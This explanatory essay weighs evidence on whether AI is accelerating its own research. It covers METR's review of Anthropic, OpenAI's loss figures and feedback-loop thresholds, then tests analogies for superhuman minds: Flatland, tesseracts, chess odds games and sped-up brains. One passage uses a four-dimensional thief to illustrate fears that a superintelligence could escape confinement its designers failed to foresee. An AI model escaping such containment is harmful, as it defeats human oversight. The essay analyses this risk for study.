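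Results on tests of particular research skills are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but mostly fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with its researchers' decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This may matter more than the amount of code models write, because choosing what to do next was expected to be one of the harder parts of research to automate.

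### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 3 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

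*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code held out of their training. Until February 2026, loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling by 2% a year to falling by 14%.

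AI assistance may have had little to do with the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another pseudonymous LessWrong user points out that it coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. If so, progress was unusually slow before the break and unusually fast after it because the company was catching up, and both effects inflate the ratio of 7.1. gw treats this explanation as the default hypothesis rather than an established fact, which seems fair.

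Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He considers loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That difference in scores amounts to more than a year's progress at the earlier pace.

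OpenAI's loss has now broken its trend while the ECI and a second index, the MCI, have not, which reverses the earlier discrepancy. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, from the Swedish news site Techkoll (2026), reports METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use a long series of tokens to solve a problem. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. METR presents this as a research note with less review than its usual reports.

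Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than additional computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated the number. The importance of algorithms makes a software-driven explosion somewhat more plausible, because a feedback loop limited to software could still improve the main source of recent progress. But people, rather than AI, may have found most of those algorithms, and they used a growing stock of chips to do it. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

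### How strong the loop would have to be

None of these figures shows by itself whether AI is helping enough to keep the acceleration going. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much help would be enough. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even after human staff, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. Researchers can apply this test to a laboratory where people still do much of the work, unlike the test of whether r is above 1.

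Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The returns to research effort, r. They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year.
- The gain in capability from better software. On the ECI this is about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling.
- The proportional increase in research effort from one additional ECI point. There is almost no direct evidence about this number.

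The third number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Suppose software efficiency doubles, and the next model scores 4.5 points higher as a result. If r is 1, the second doubling comes as quickly as the first only if the better model doubles research effort, so each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

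To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of that time. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff say, productivity has risen about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If AI only doubles productivity, the gain is about 4% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

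So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period as a whole. But 9% is an average, and the latest points may matter more than the earlier ones. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use, an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, r would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their figure for current gains. Kaplan's remark about overestimated training compute supports a higher estimate of efficiency growth, since models that used less computing power than outsiders thought must owe more to better software. But research effort has probably also grown faster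 than threefold now that the companies run so many coding agents, which would raise the threshold again.

### The choice of scale

Statements such as "twice as fast" also assume that a point on the scale means the same amount of progress everywhere. Chess ratings, which are logarithmic, show how much can depend on this. If one player's Elo rating is D points higher than another's, the formula for the share of the points that the stronger player should win is

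E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Imagine a program that gains 100 points a year, playing against an opponent that never improves and was its equal at the start.

| Year | Rating lead | Expected share of points | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 90.9% | 10 |
| 8 | 800 | 99.0% | 100 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

For the same games, the rating rises in a straight line, the ratio of points won to points lost grows exponentially, by about 78% a year, and the expected share of points barely changes after year eight.

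METR's estimate has the same problem in a milder form. On dprkay's graph, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year, so it must have risen by about 15 before. If these points are worth the same as Epoch's, the earlier pace was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 10 every year, and the present pace by almost 90. The pace has therefore doubled if measured in index points, but increased far more if measured in compute. It is safer to say that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one, as METR's figures imply. Even this assumes that the old trend would have continued as a straight line on the index. There is some basis for that assumption, because ECI scores have risen fairly steadily with each multiplication of computing power.

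METR's time horizon has a different weakness. A system could have an infinite time horizon without being superhuman in general. An infinite time horizon would only mean that the system could do tasks of the kind METR tests, however long, at the required success rate. The system might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power, or do much harder ones.

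Current tests can measure AI abilities only up to a limit. According to Ord, METR's tasks go up to 16 hours of human working time, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. An apparent acceleration could therefore be a statistical artefact. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. A real intelligence explosion would presumably exhaust the tests even faster.

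### A single speed-up or the start of a runaway

Ord shows that even knowing exactly how capable AI has been at every moment until today would not settle whether its growth is heading for infinity.

He reasons that, as with the successive doublings, capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the times needed for all further gains add up to a finite total. (If capability A grows at a rate f(A), this total is the integral of 1/f(A) from the present level upwards.) Measurements cover only gains that AI has already made. Whatever the pace of those gains, later ones could come slowly enough to make the total infinite or fast enough to make it finite.

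Growth can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity, the point at which capability would become infinite. For example, suppose capability grows at a rate of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It rises more than a thousandfold in a year but is still finite at every later date.

If growth follows dA/dt = kA^p forever, a short stretch of data is enough to estimate p and get a definite answer about whether an explosion will happen. But that answer depends mostly on the assumption about growth. Even if the assumption holds, noise in the data would make a p of 0.95 very hard to tell from a p of 1.05. Ord still counts signs of increasing returns as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether the returns are rising and how far the generation time can fall, and he suggests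 requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

His result is about infinite growth, which hardly anybody expects. An intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense is easier to confirm, because people could see years of progress happening in months, but they could confirm it only once it was under way. Predicting whether a twofold speed-up will become a tenfold one also requires extrapolating the curve, though not as far.

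There are also good reasons why an acceleration might stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some of the algorithms a laboratory needs but not others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the laboratory's overall efficiency would only double. Progress could speed up considerably as efficiency approached that limit, then stall. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can at most double its speed on that chip.

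Burtsev also finds that, conversely, a real runaway can be too slow to notice at first. In his model, gains amplify themselves only very gradually when the reproduction number is just above 1. Suppose that it is 1.1, that improvements take six months to feed back into research, and that without feedback an improvement's effect would fade at a continuous rate of 100% a year. By his formula, the effect then grows by less than 7% a year. A new training method that permanently doubled the pace of progress in a single step would look far more like an explosion.

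Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. To detect one, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of AI, how much each generation helps to build the next and how quickly the problems get harder. Anthropic's apparent doubling is much too recent for measurements over several generations.

### Evidence that only the companies have

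The companies hold most of the data needed for such measurements. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the omitted material. But according to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks. The public can read that METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration, but cannot check how hard the obstacles are to overcome.

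A company's public statements can also differ from its private estimates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

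A company can have competitive reasons for secrecy without acting in bad faith. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Because each company has a reason to wait for the others to publish first, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how far AI has automated research, along with the figures on algorithms and spending that Cunningham and colleagues have asked for.

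Such reports would help, but full access does not seem to be enough. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible explanations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

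## The fourth spatial dimension as an analogy for a superhuman mind

The measurements so far cover AI systems that people can still test, but an intelligence explosion could produce minds far more capable than any human's, and nobody has observed one. People therefore use analogies to reason about such minds, including one from geometry. Space as we know it has three directions at right angles to one another: left–right, forward–back and up–down. Hardly anybody can picture a fourth direction at right angles to all three, and we may be just as unable to picture a mind far more capable than ours.

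People cannot picture a fourth spatial dimension, but its geometry is simple enough to work out exactly how much they can know about it. It is less clear how much of this applies to a superhuman mind.

### The sphere's visit to Flatland

Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884) is set on a flat surface. Its inhabitants are lines, triangles and other figures that slide along it and have no notion of up or down. A Sphere from the world of three dimensions visits the narrator, a Square.

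A flat world can hold only one slice of a Sphere at a time, so the Square meets what feels like a perfect circle that keeps changing size. When the Sphere rises out of the flat world, the circle shrinks to a point and vanishes. The Square accepts that this happened but begins to suspect that the Sphere is a clever juggler. The Sphere tells him that there is a third dimension, up above and down below, which the Square takes to mean north and south. The Square reasonably offers to believe that he himself has "height" if the Sphere can measure it or show him its direction, but the Sphere can do neither.

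The Sphere then tries arithmetic. A moving point traces a line, which has two ends, and a moving line traces a square, which has four corners, so a square that moved upward would trace a solid with eight. The Square works out that number himself, then loses his temper and attacks the Sphere. The Sphere takes a tablet of accounts out of a locked cupboard without opening the door, and touches the Square inside his stomach. Finally the Sphere pulls him out of the surface, and the Square looks down into his own house and sees everyone in it at once.

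Once the Square understands solids, he extends the arithmetic to a fourth dimension. A moving cube should trace a shape with 16 corners and eight cubes for its sides, so he begs the Sphere to take him to the land where such shapes exist. The Sphere replies that there is no such land and that the idea is "utterly inconceivable".

The Sphere and the Square both make mistakes that also appear in arguments about AI. The Sphere treats his failure to conceive of a fourth dimension as proof that there isn't one, although the Square had just made the same mistake about the third. The Square correctly describes a four-dimensional figure and infers from the description that four-dimensional space must exist.

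Like the Sphere, the mathematical establishment in Britain at the time generally refused to admit that geometries with more than three dimensions were conceivable, according to Science News' *A Stranger from Spaceland*.

### Working up from fewer dimensions

The mathematician Charles Howard Hinton wrote an essay called "What is the fourth dimension?" in 1880. According to an account quoted in Mind Matters' *Hard Problem of Consciousness Solved?*, he used worlds with fewer dimensions than ours to work out what a world with one more would be like. He also coined the word "tesseract" for the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube.

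The method works because each figure comes from the previous one by the same step. The previous figure slides a distance equal to its side, in a new direction at right angles to all the directions it already has. Every part of the figure then appears twice, at the start and end of the slide. Every part also leaves a trail with one more dimension than itself, so a corner leaves an edge, an edge leaves a square, and a square leaves a cube.

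A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 square faces. Sliding it along a fourth dimension, perpendicular to the other three, forms a tesseract with 2 × 8 = 16 corners. The cube's start and end positions contribute 2 × 12 = 24 edges, and its corners trace 8 more, for a total of 32. The two positions also contribute 2 × 6 = 12 squares, and the cube's edges trace 12 more, for a total of 24. The tesseract's 8 cubes are the one at the start, the one at the end and the 6 traced by the cube's faces.

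| Figure | Corners | Edges | Squares | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Tesseract | 16 | 32 | 24 | 8 |

Coordinates let us check the number of edges independently and find the distance between opposite corners, all without picturing the tesseract. Each corner is a list of four numbers, each 0 or 1. Changing one number moves you along an edge to a neighbouring corner, so 4 edges meet at each of the 16 corners. That makes 64 ends of edges, and since each edge has two ends, there are 32 edges. If each side has length 1, the distance between opposite corners is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

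Simply continuing a pattern can give the wrong answer, though. There are infinitely many regular polygons (triangle, square, pentagon and so on) but only five regular solids. Someone continuing this pattern would probably expect five or fewer regular figures in four dimensions, but there are six, and in every higher dimension there are three. The count of corners is reliable because one can prove each step, but the Sphere expected the Square to accept it from the series 1, 2, 4, which is weak evidence on its own.

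In his later book *The Fourth Dimension*, Hinton asked whether he could form an intuition of a four-dimensional object, and found that all he could do was present to himself a sequence of solids. A four-dimensional ball gives the simplest such sequence. Suppose that its radius is 5 and that it moves along the fourth direction through our space. When its centre is a distance d from our space, Pythagoras's theorem gives the radius r of the part we would see:

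r = √(25 − d²)

When d is 3, r is 4. If the ball moves one unit per second, a point appears in mid-air, and a second later it is a solid ball of radius 3. The radius is 4 after two seconds and 5 after five. The solid ball then shrinks through the same sizes in reverse and vanishes ten seconds after the point appeared.

Somebody who had never heard of a fourth dimension could record all this correctly and conclude that the object was inflating and deflating. But the four-dimensional explanation makes a definite prediction about how fast the ball grows. If it grew at some other rate, it would not be a rigid four-dimensional ball moving at a steady speed. (If it grew at the right rate, it might still be a balloon with a well-programmed pump.)

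A being that could move in the fourth direction could also empty a locked safe, much as the Sphere took the tablet. *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008) explains why ordinary walls would not stop it. Four line segments can imprison a bug on a flat surface, but the bug can pass over them if somebody lifts it slightly. Likewise, the walls of a room confine only a person who cannot move in a fourth direction.

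Suppose the safe is at position 0 in the fourth direction and has a gold bar inside. The being moves the bar to position 1 in that direction, then ten metres sideways, then back to position 0. The bar is now outside the safe. All the steel is at position 0, and the bar was at position 1 when it moved sideways, so it never passed through steel and a thicker door would not have stopped it.

People who worry about confining a superintelligence similarly fear that a plan could block every way out its designers can think of and still miss one. The safe illustrates this fear well but gives no reason to think the fear is justified, because the example assumes that the extra way out exists.

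### Learning to navigate four dimensions

People can learn their way around a four-dimensional space even if they cannot picture it. Aflalo and Graziano, of Princeton University, had five adults play a computer game in which they travelled along a corridor in simulated four-dimensional space. The corridor had three right-angled bends. One went left or right, one went up or down, and one went along the fourth dimension, whose two directions the game labelled "hot" and "cold". At the end, players had to point straight back to the start, which they could no longer see, and the game told them how many degrees they were off. They practised at home, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks.

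Pointing at random gives an average error of 90 degrees. A player who understood three of the dimensions perfectly and ignored the fourth would average 28 degrees. Aflalo and Graziano therefore counted only errors clearly below 28 degrees as convincing evidence of four-dimensional reasoning. Over their last ten attempts, four of the five players averaged between about 8 and 17 degrees. The fifth still averaged 28 degrees after more than 160 attempts.

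The improvement came in steps. One player started with an error of 97 degrees, no better than chance, levelled off at about 46 after some 20 attempts, and stayed there until roughly the 140th. Over the next 50 or so attempts the error fell to about 16. The fastest learner needed only about 30 attempts to get below the 28-degree mark.

Players could not succeed by navigating as usual and keeping a separate tally for hot and cold, because they had to turn at every bend and each turn swapped the directions. A corridor that had run towards "hot" might now lie to their left. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reports an objection that players could have solved the task with algebra, without a four-dimensional mental map. This objection matters a great deal for the question of how the brain represents space, but much less for the analogy,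 because somebody who gets the right answer by algebra is still reasoning correctly about something they cannot picture.

Ogmen and colleagues also describe an experiment that Michael Ambinder and others published in 2009. Four adults watched successive slices of the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron, as if they were walking past it along the fourth direction. They judged either the distance between two corners or an angle. Depending on the person and the task, the true values accounted for 29% to 81% of the variation in their answers.

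Nobody told these participants whether they were right, so they could not have learned by trial and error which visible cues went with good scores. This is an advantage over the maze. But a length is one-dimensional and an angle two-dimensional, even inside a four-dimensional object, so a later study asked three adults to judge four-dimensional volume. Their answers also rose with the true values, though researchers have since disputed whether even this task requires a four-dimensional representation.

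In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (2023), He, Nguyen and colleagues used a virtual reality headset to show people two moving wireframe objects and asked which one was keeping its shape. When the five participants could move their heads, they were right about 97% of the time for cubes and about 91% of the time for tesseracts. The difference was not statistically significant, but with five people only a large difference would be. The researchers call this "3 1/2 D perception" because the participants could use four-dimensional information, but there was no evidence that they fully experienced a fourth dimension.

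All these experiments are tiny, and most participants were students, so we cannot estimate from them what share of people could learn to do this. But a few clear successes are enough to refute the idea that nobody can reason reliably about what they cannot picture.

### What imagination shows about likelihood

Failing to imagine something is evidence against it only if the failure would be less likely if the thing were real. People who grew up among three-dimensional objects would find a fourth spatial dimension equally hard to picture whether there was none or there was one too small to notice. Their difficulty is therefore no evidence against such a dimension, and someone who gave it a 10% chance before trying to picture it should still give it 10% afterward.

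Failing to imagine something is sometimes good evidence that it can't be done. Suppose a locksmith thinks there is an even chance that a lock has a weakness, and that if it has one she would find it four times out of five. If she searches and finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls to one in six. Her failure is informative because she has opened many locks. Nobody has comparable experience with minds far more capable than ours, so "I can't imagine how it would do that" is a weak argument.

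Even physicists can rule things out too quickly this way. *A Collection of Exercises in Two-Dimensional Physics, Part 1* discusses Michio Kaku's argument that life could not exist in two dimensions because a digestive tract would cut a flat animal in half. The argument fails for an animal that takes in food and expels waste through the same opening. According to the paper, a detailed model of two-dimensional life already exists.

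A coherent description is equally weak evidence that something exists. Mathematicians can describe spaces of four, ten or a hundred dimensions without contradiction, and could do so whatever the true number was. String theory requires 10 or 11 dimensions, including time, but physicists look for measurable effects rather than treating its coherence as proof. In three-dimensional space, gravity becomes four times weaker when the distance doubles, because it spreads over a sphere with four times the surface area. If it could also spread into a fourth spatial dimension, it would become eight times weaker with each doubling, at distances much smaller than the size of that dimension. Physicists have measured gravity at distances of less than a tenth of a millimetre without finding this effect, so any extra dimension of this kind must be very small. The Square asked for a similar test when he told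 the Sphere to measure his height.

A post at Econlib (2013) makes this objection to the intelligence explosion. It argues that although we can imagine someone smart enough to make himself smarter, again and again, until lesser minds cannot understand him, observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. That is right, but the objection was stronger in 2013 than it is now, because we now have relevant observations. These include the estimates of research returns and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, though they are hard to interpret. Our estimate of the probability of an explosion should depend on such observations and very little on how easily we can picture one.

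### How far the comparison carries over to minds

Mathematicians can extend three-dimensional space to four dimensions by giving each point a fourth coordinate and adding a fourth term to Pythagoras's theorem. They can then count the edges of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, without being able to see it. Intelligence has no comparable axioms, so nobody can extend a description of a human mind in the same way and calculate what the resulting mind would do.

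Intelligence also has no agreed number of dimensions. Kevin Kelly, who writes The Technium, says the most common misconception about AI is that intelligence has only one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise argues that a system could make glaring errors and still have outstanding general intelligence, or do very well on an IQ test without having broad abilities. Mental abilities such as memory and ingenuity could each be called a dimension, but not in the geometrical sense, because they are not interchangeable the way height and width are. Aflalo and Graziano make the same point about physical qualities such as weight. Turning a box on its side can swap its height and width, but no rotation turns its weight into height.

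A more capable mind might also just be better at things we can already do. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory* describes a mind that generalises better than ours and so more easily gets from an ordinary Rubik's Cube to a four-dimensional "Rubik's Tesseract". Such a mind would be faster than people at tasks they can already do, and we could in principle understand everything about it. That would be enough for an intelligence explosion, so the hypothesis does not depend on superhuman minds being unimaginable.

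Abbott's Sphere has a better view than the Square but is not obviously more intelligent. He is impatient, and the Square is the one who thinks of the fourth dimension. The Sphere even remarks that any pickpocket in his country can see as much as he does, and that seeing it makes nobody more just or more merciful. The analogy therefore exaggerates what intelligence alone can do. Even a very clever burglar confined to three dimensions needs the combination, a drill or an accomplice to open a safe.

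*Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026) makes a similar comparison with Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. It treats human thought in words as the shadow of a higher-dimensional structure, and a superintelligence as a mind that works with the structure itself. But the paper's dimensions are quantities that describe the state of a mind, and human brains have many of these too. Ogmen and colleagues note that the brain represents an object's brightness, hue and texture as well as its position, but representing these properties does not help people see a fourth spatial dimension.

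*A blind spot for large language models* (2023) reverses the roles by placing the language model in Flatland. It describes an imaginary creature whose universe contains only the symbols 1 and 2, and a friend who also has a 3. The creature can combine its symbols in infinitely many ways but can never make a 3. However, it could write 11 for 1, 12 for 2 and 21 for 3, and so copy anything its friend had written. It is harder to say whether the creature would then understand everything its friend meant.

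*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing language models may already use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Researchers could still find where in a model such a distinction occurs, measure when it is active, and alter it to see what changes, much as people can study a tesseract without picturing it.

Pierucci and colleagues argue partly from mathematics. All finite descriptions can go in one endless list, but an idealised model's internal states have too many possible properties for even an endless list, so some of those properties have no description. But the same is true of a pendulum's possible positions, so this gives no particular reason to expect indescribable concepts in a trained model. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether models use distinctions that can't be described is an empirical question.

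*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) conjectures the opposite, that AI systems have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and impossible for people to understand. It treats this conjecture as central to research into how neural networks work. Under this conjecture, some concepts may be foreign to us at first but learnable with effort or a good explanation. The four-dimensional maze is encouraging because a bend towards "hot" looks like a dead end to a beginner, yet most of the players learned to find their way back through it. But they had a computer programmed with the rules that corrected them after every attempt, and nobody could yet build one for the concepts of a far more capable mind.

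## Other analogies for a mind far more capable than ours

Most other analogies for a superintelligence start from familiar things, such as chimpanzees, chess players, fast thinkers and big companies. They describe different ways of being more capable than a person, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organizing them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice.

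Bostrom thinks each kind could eventually build the other two. Until then, they would be good at different things. According to the guide, a person who thought ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

### A human seen by a chimpanzee

A quality superintelligence might be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, or ants. A chimpanzee could watch a physicist at a blackboard for years without learning what an equation is, and more time or more chimpanzees would presumably not help.

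If the comparison holds, people would be poor judges of how far AI had surpassed them. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky remarks that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the difference between Einstein and the village idiot. Two superintelligences might likewise look much the same to us even if one were far more capable than the other.

But people, unlike chimpanzees, can ask for an explanation in smaller steps, write it down, check parts of it and return to it the next day. The players in the four-dimensional maze learned to find their way through a space they couldn't picture, and no chimpanzee has the tools to do anything similar with physics. Replacing the chimpanzee with an ant makes the gap in the analogy larger, but it adds no evidence that the real gap would be that large.

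The physicist's advantage also doesn't come only from her brain. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, stress what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet", by which knowledge accumulates over generations so that nobody has to rediscover all of it. The physicist draws on several thousand years of other people's work. A human who grew up without language or teaching would be much less impressive, so the analogy is partly about a collective mind rather than a single one.

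### The stronger chess player

Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can make a character faster or better informed than himself, but he can't give the character a cleverer idea than any he can think of. Vinge came to believe that extrapolation fails completely once a character is smarter than the author.

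Chess suggests that he was too pessimistic. If you could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. Its programmers couldn't do this, but they knew that it would try to win and that it would probably beat almost anyone. Arbital calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less sure what it will do but more sure how things will turn out.

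You can be more certain of how a game will end than of the moves that lead there. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. On every turn, your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

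A surprising move also means something different from each player. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and you are in more trouble than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You expect to lose to Deep Blue because you separately believe it is good at choosing moves, and your probabilities for single moves don't contain that belief.

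We can expect a strong chess program to win because we know its goal and have records of thousands of finished games. A superintelligence would have no such record when it first appeared, and people might be wrong about its goal. Arbital argues that we could still infer something. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that it was built to move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. That inference is reasonable, but it is much weaker than knowing who will win.

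The stronger player can also lose if it starts at a large enough disadvantage. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing the program Stockfish with some of its pieces missing. On equal terms, an amateur of titotal's strength would have about one chance in 1.3 million of winning. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops it lost about half, and without a rook only about one in fifty. By the usual count a rook is worth nearly as much as two bishops, but it sits in a corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back the difference.

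Other programs have since done far better with such handicaps. In May 2025, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025), the world number two, Hikaru Nakamura, lost 14–2 to a program that its developers had tuned to play without one of its knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the program gave up its queen and the human only a knight, a deficit of about six pawns, the same as Stockfish's without its bishops. The program scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong titled players. The only player to reach an even score was the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, who beat it 20–14 after the organizer gave the humans an extra second per move.

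The humans had about three minutes each for a whole game, and the organizer, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, is sure the program would do noticeably worse with every minute added. So the handicap a more capable player can overcome depends on how well its methods suit playing from behind and how quickly the opponent has to respond. Anyone who uses chess to argue that a superintelligence would or wouldn't beat humanity has to guess what those conditions would be.

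Some games also leave little room for skill. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* notes that anybody can draw at tic-tac-toe against any AI, because the game has so few possible moves. Other matters are too chaotic for anyone to foresee. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Small errors in what a forecaster knows grow until the forecast is useless, and a cleverer forecaster could predict only somewhat further ahead.

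Being able to predict somewhat further ahead can still matter a lot. In a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Most participants were evidently far from the limit of what can be predicted, and there is no sign that the best had reached it either.

Chess illustrates two of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence, speed and quality. Deep Blue was a speed superintelligence within one small domain, since it beat people largely by examining far more positions than they could. A grandmaster who beats an amateur with the same time on the clock illustrates a difference in the quality of thinking.

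### A human mind run a million times faster

The analogy for pure speed is a copy of a human brain running on a fast computer. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom on what such a copy could do. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The last figure is, if anything, low, because a million working days is about 4,000 years of ordinary employment.

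The analogy of a human mind running faster lets us calculate more than any other, because it needs no new kind of thought and we know what a person can do in a year. Bostrom exaggerates only in his example of a falling teacup, where he imagines that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed would watch the cup fall for several hours. A cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem to that mind like an hour and a quarter.

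The cup example also shows a drawback of speed. To the mind, everything outside the computer would seem to happen ten thousand times more slowly, and a three-month training run would seem to last 2,500 years. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age without many experiments on cells. He is right about biology, but mathematics needs hardly any experiments, and AI research lies somewhere in between. Any assessment of how likely an intelligence explosion is therefore depends heavily on estimates of how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow AI research.

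Speed might not be enough even for work that consists only of thinking. In 1993 Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. It presumably would not. A sped-up person would be much better placed, since people can learn from books and their own mistakes, but a thousand years of work by one mediocre physicist might still not produce general relativity.

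The speed of such a mind is also hard to estimate. Bostrom notes that electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons. But a computer may need a very large number of operations to imitate one neuron, so the ratio between the speeds of the two minds could be quite different.

### Organizations and societies

A large company is already more capable than any individual human, since no one person could design, manufacture and sell an airliner. Evans and colleagues mention corporations and states, which act in ways that no member fully controls. They also describe a Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and they write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

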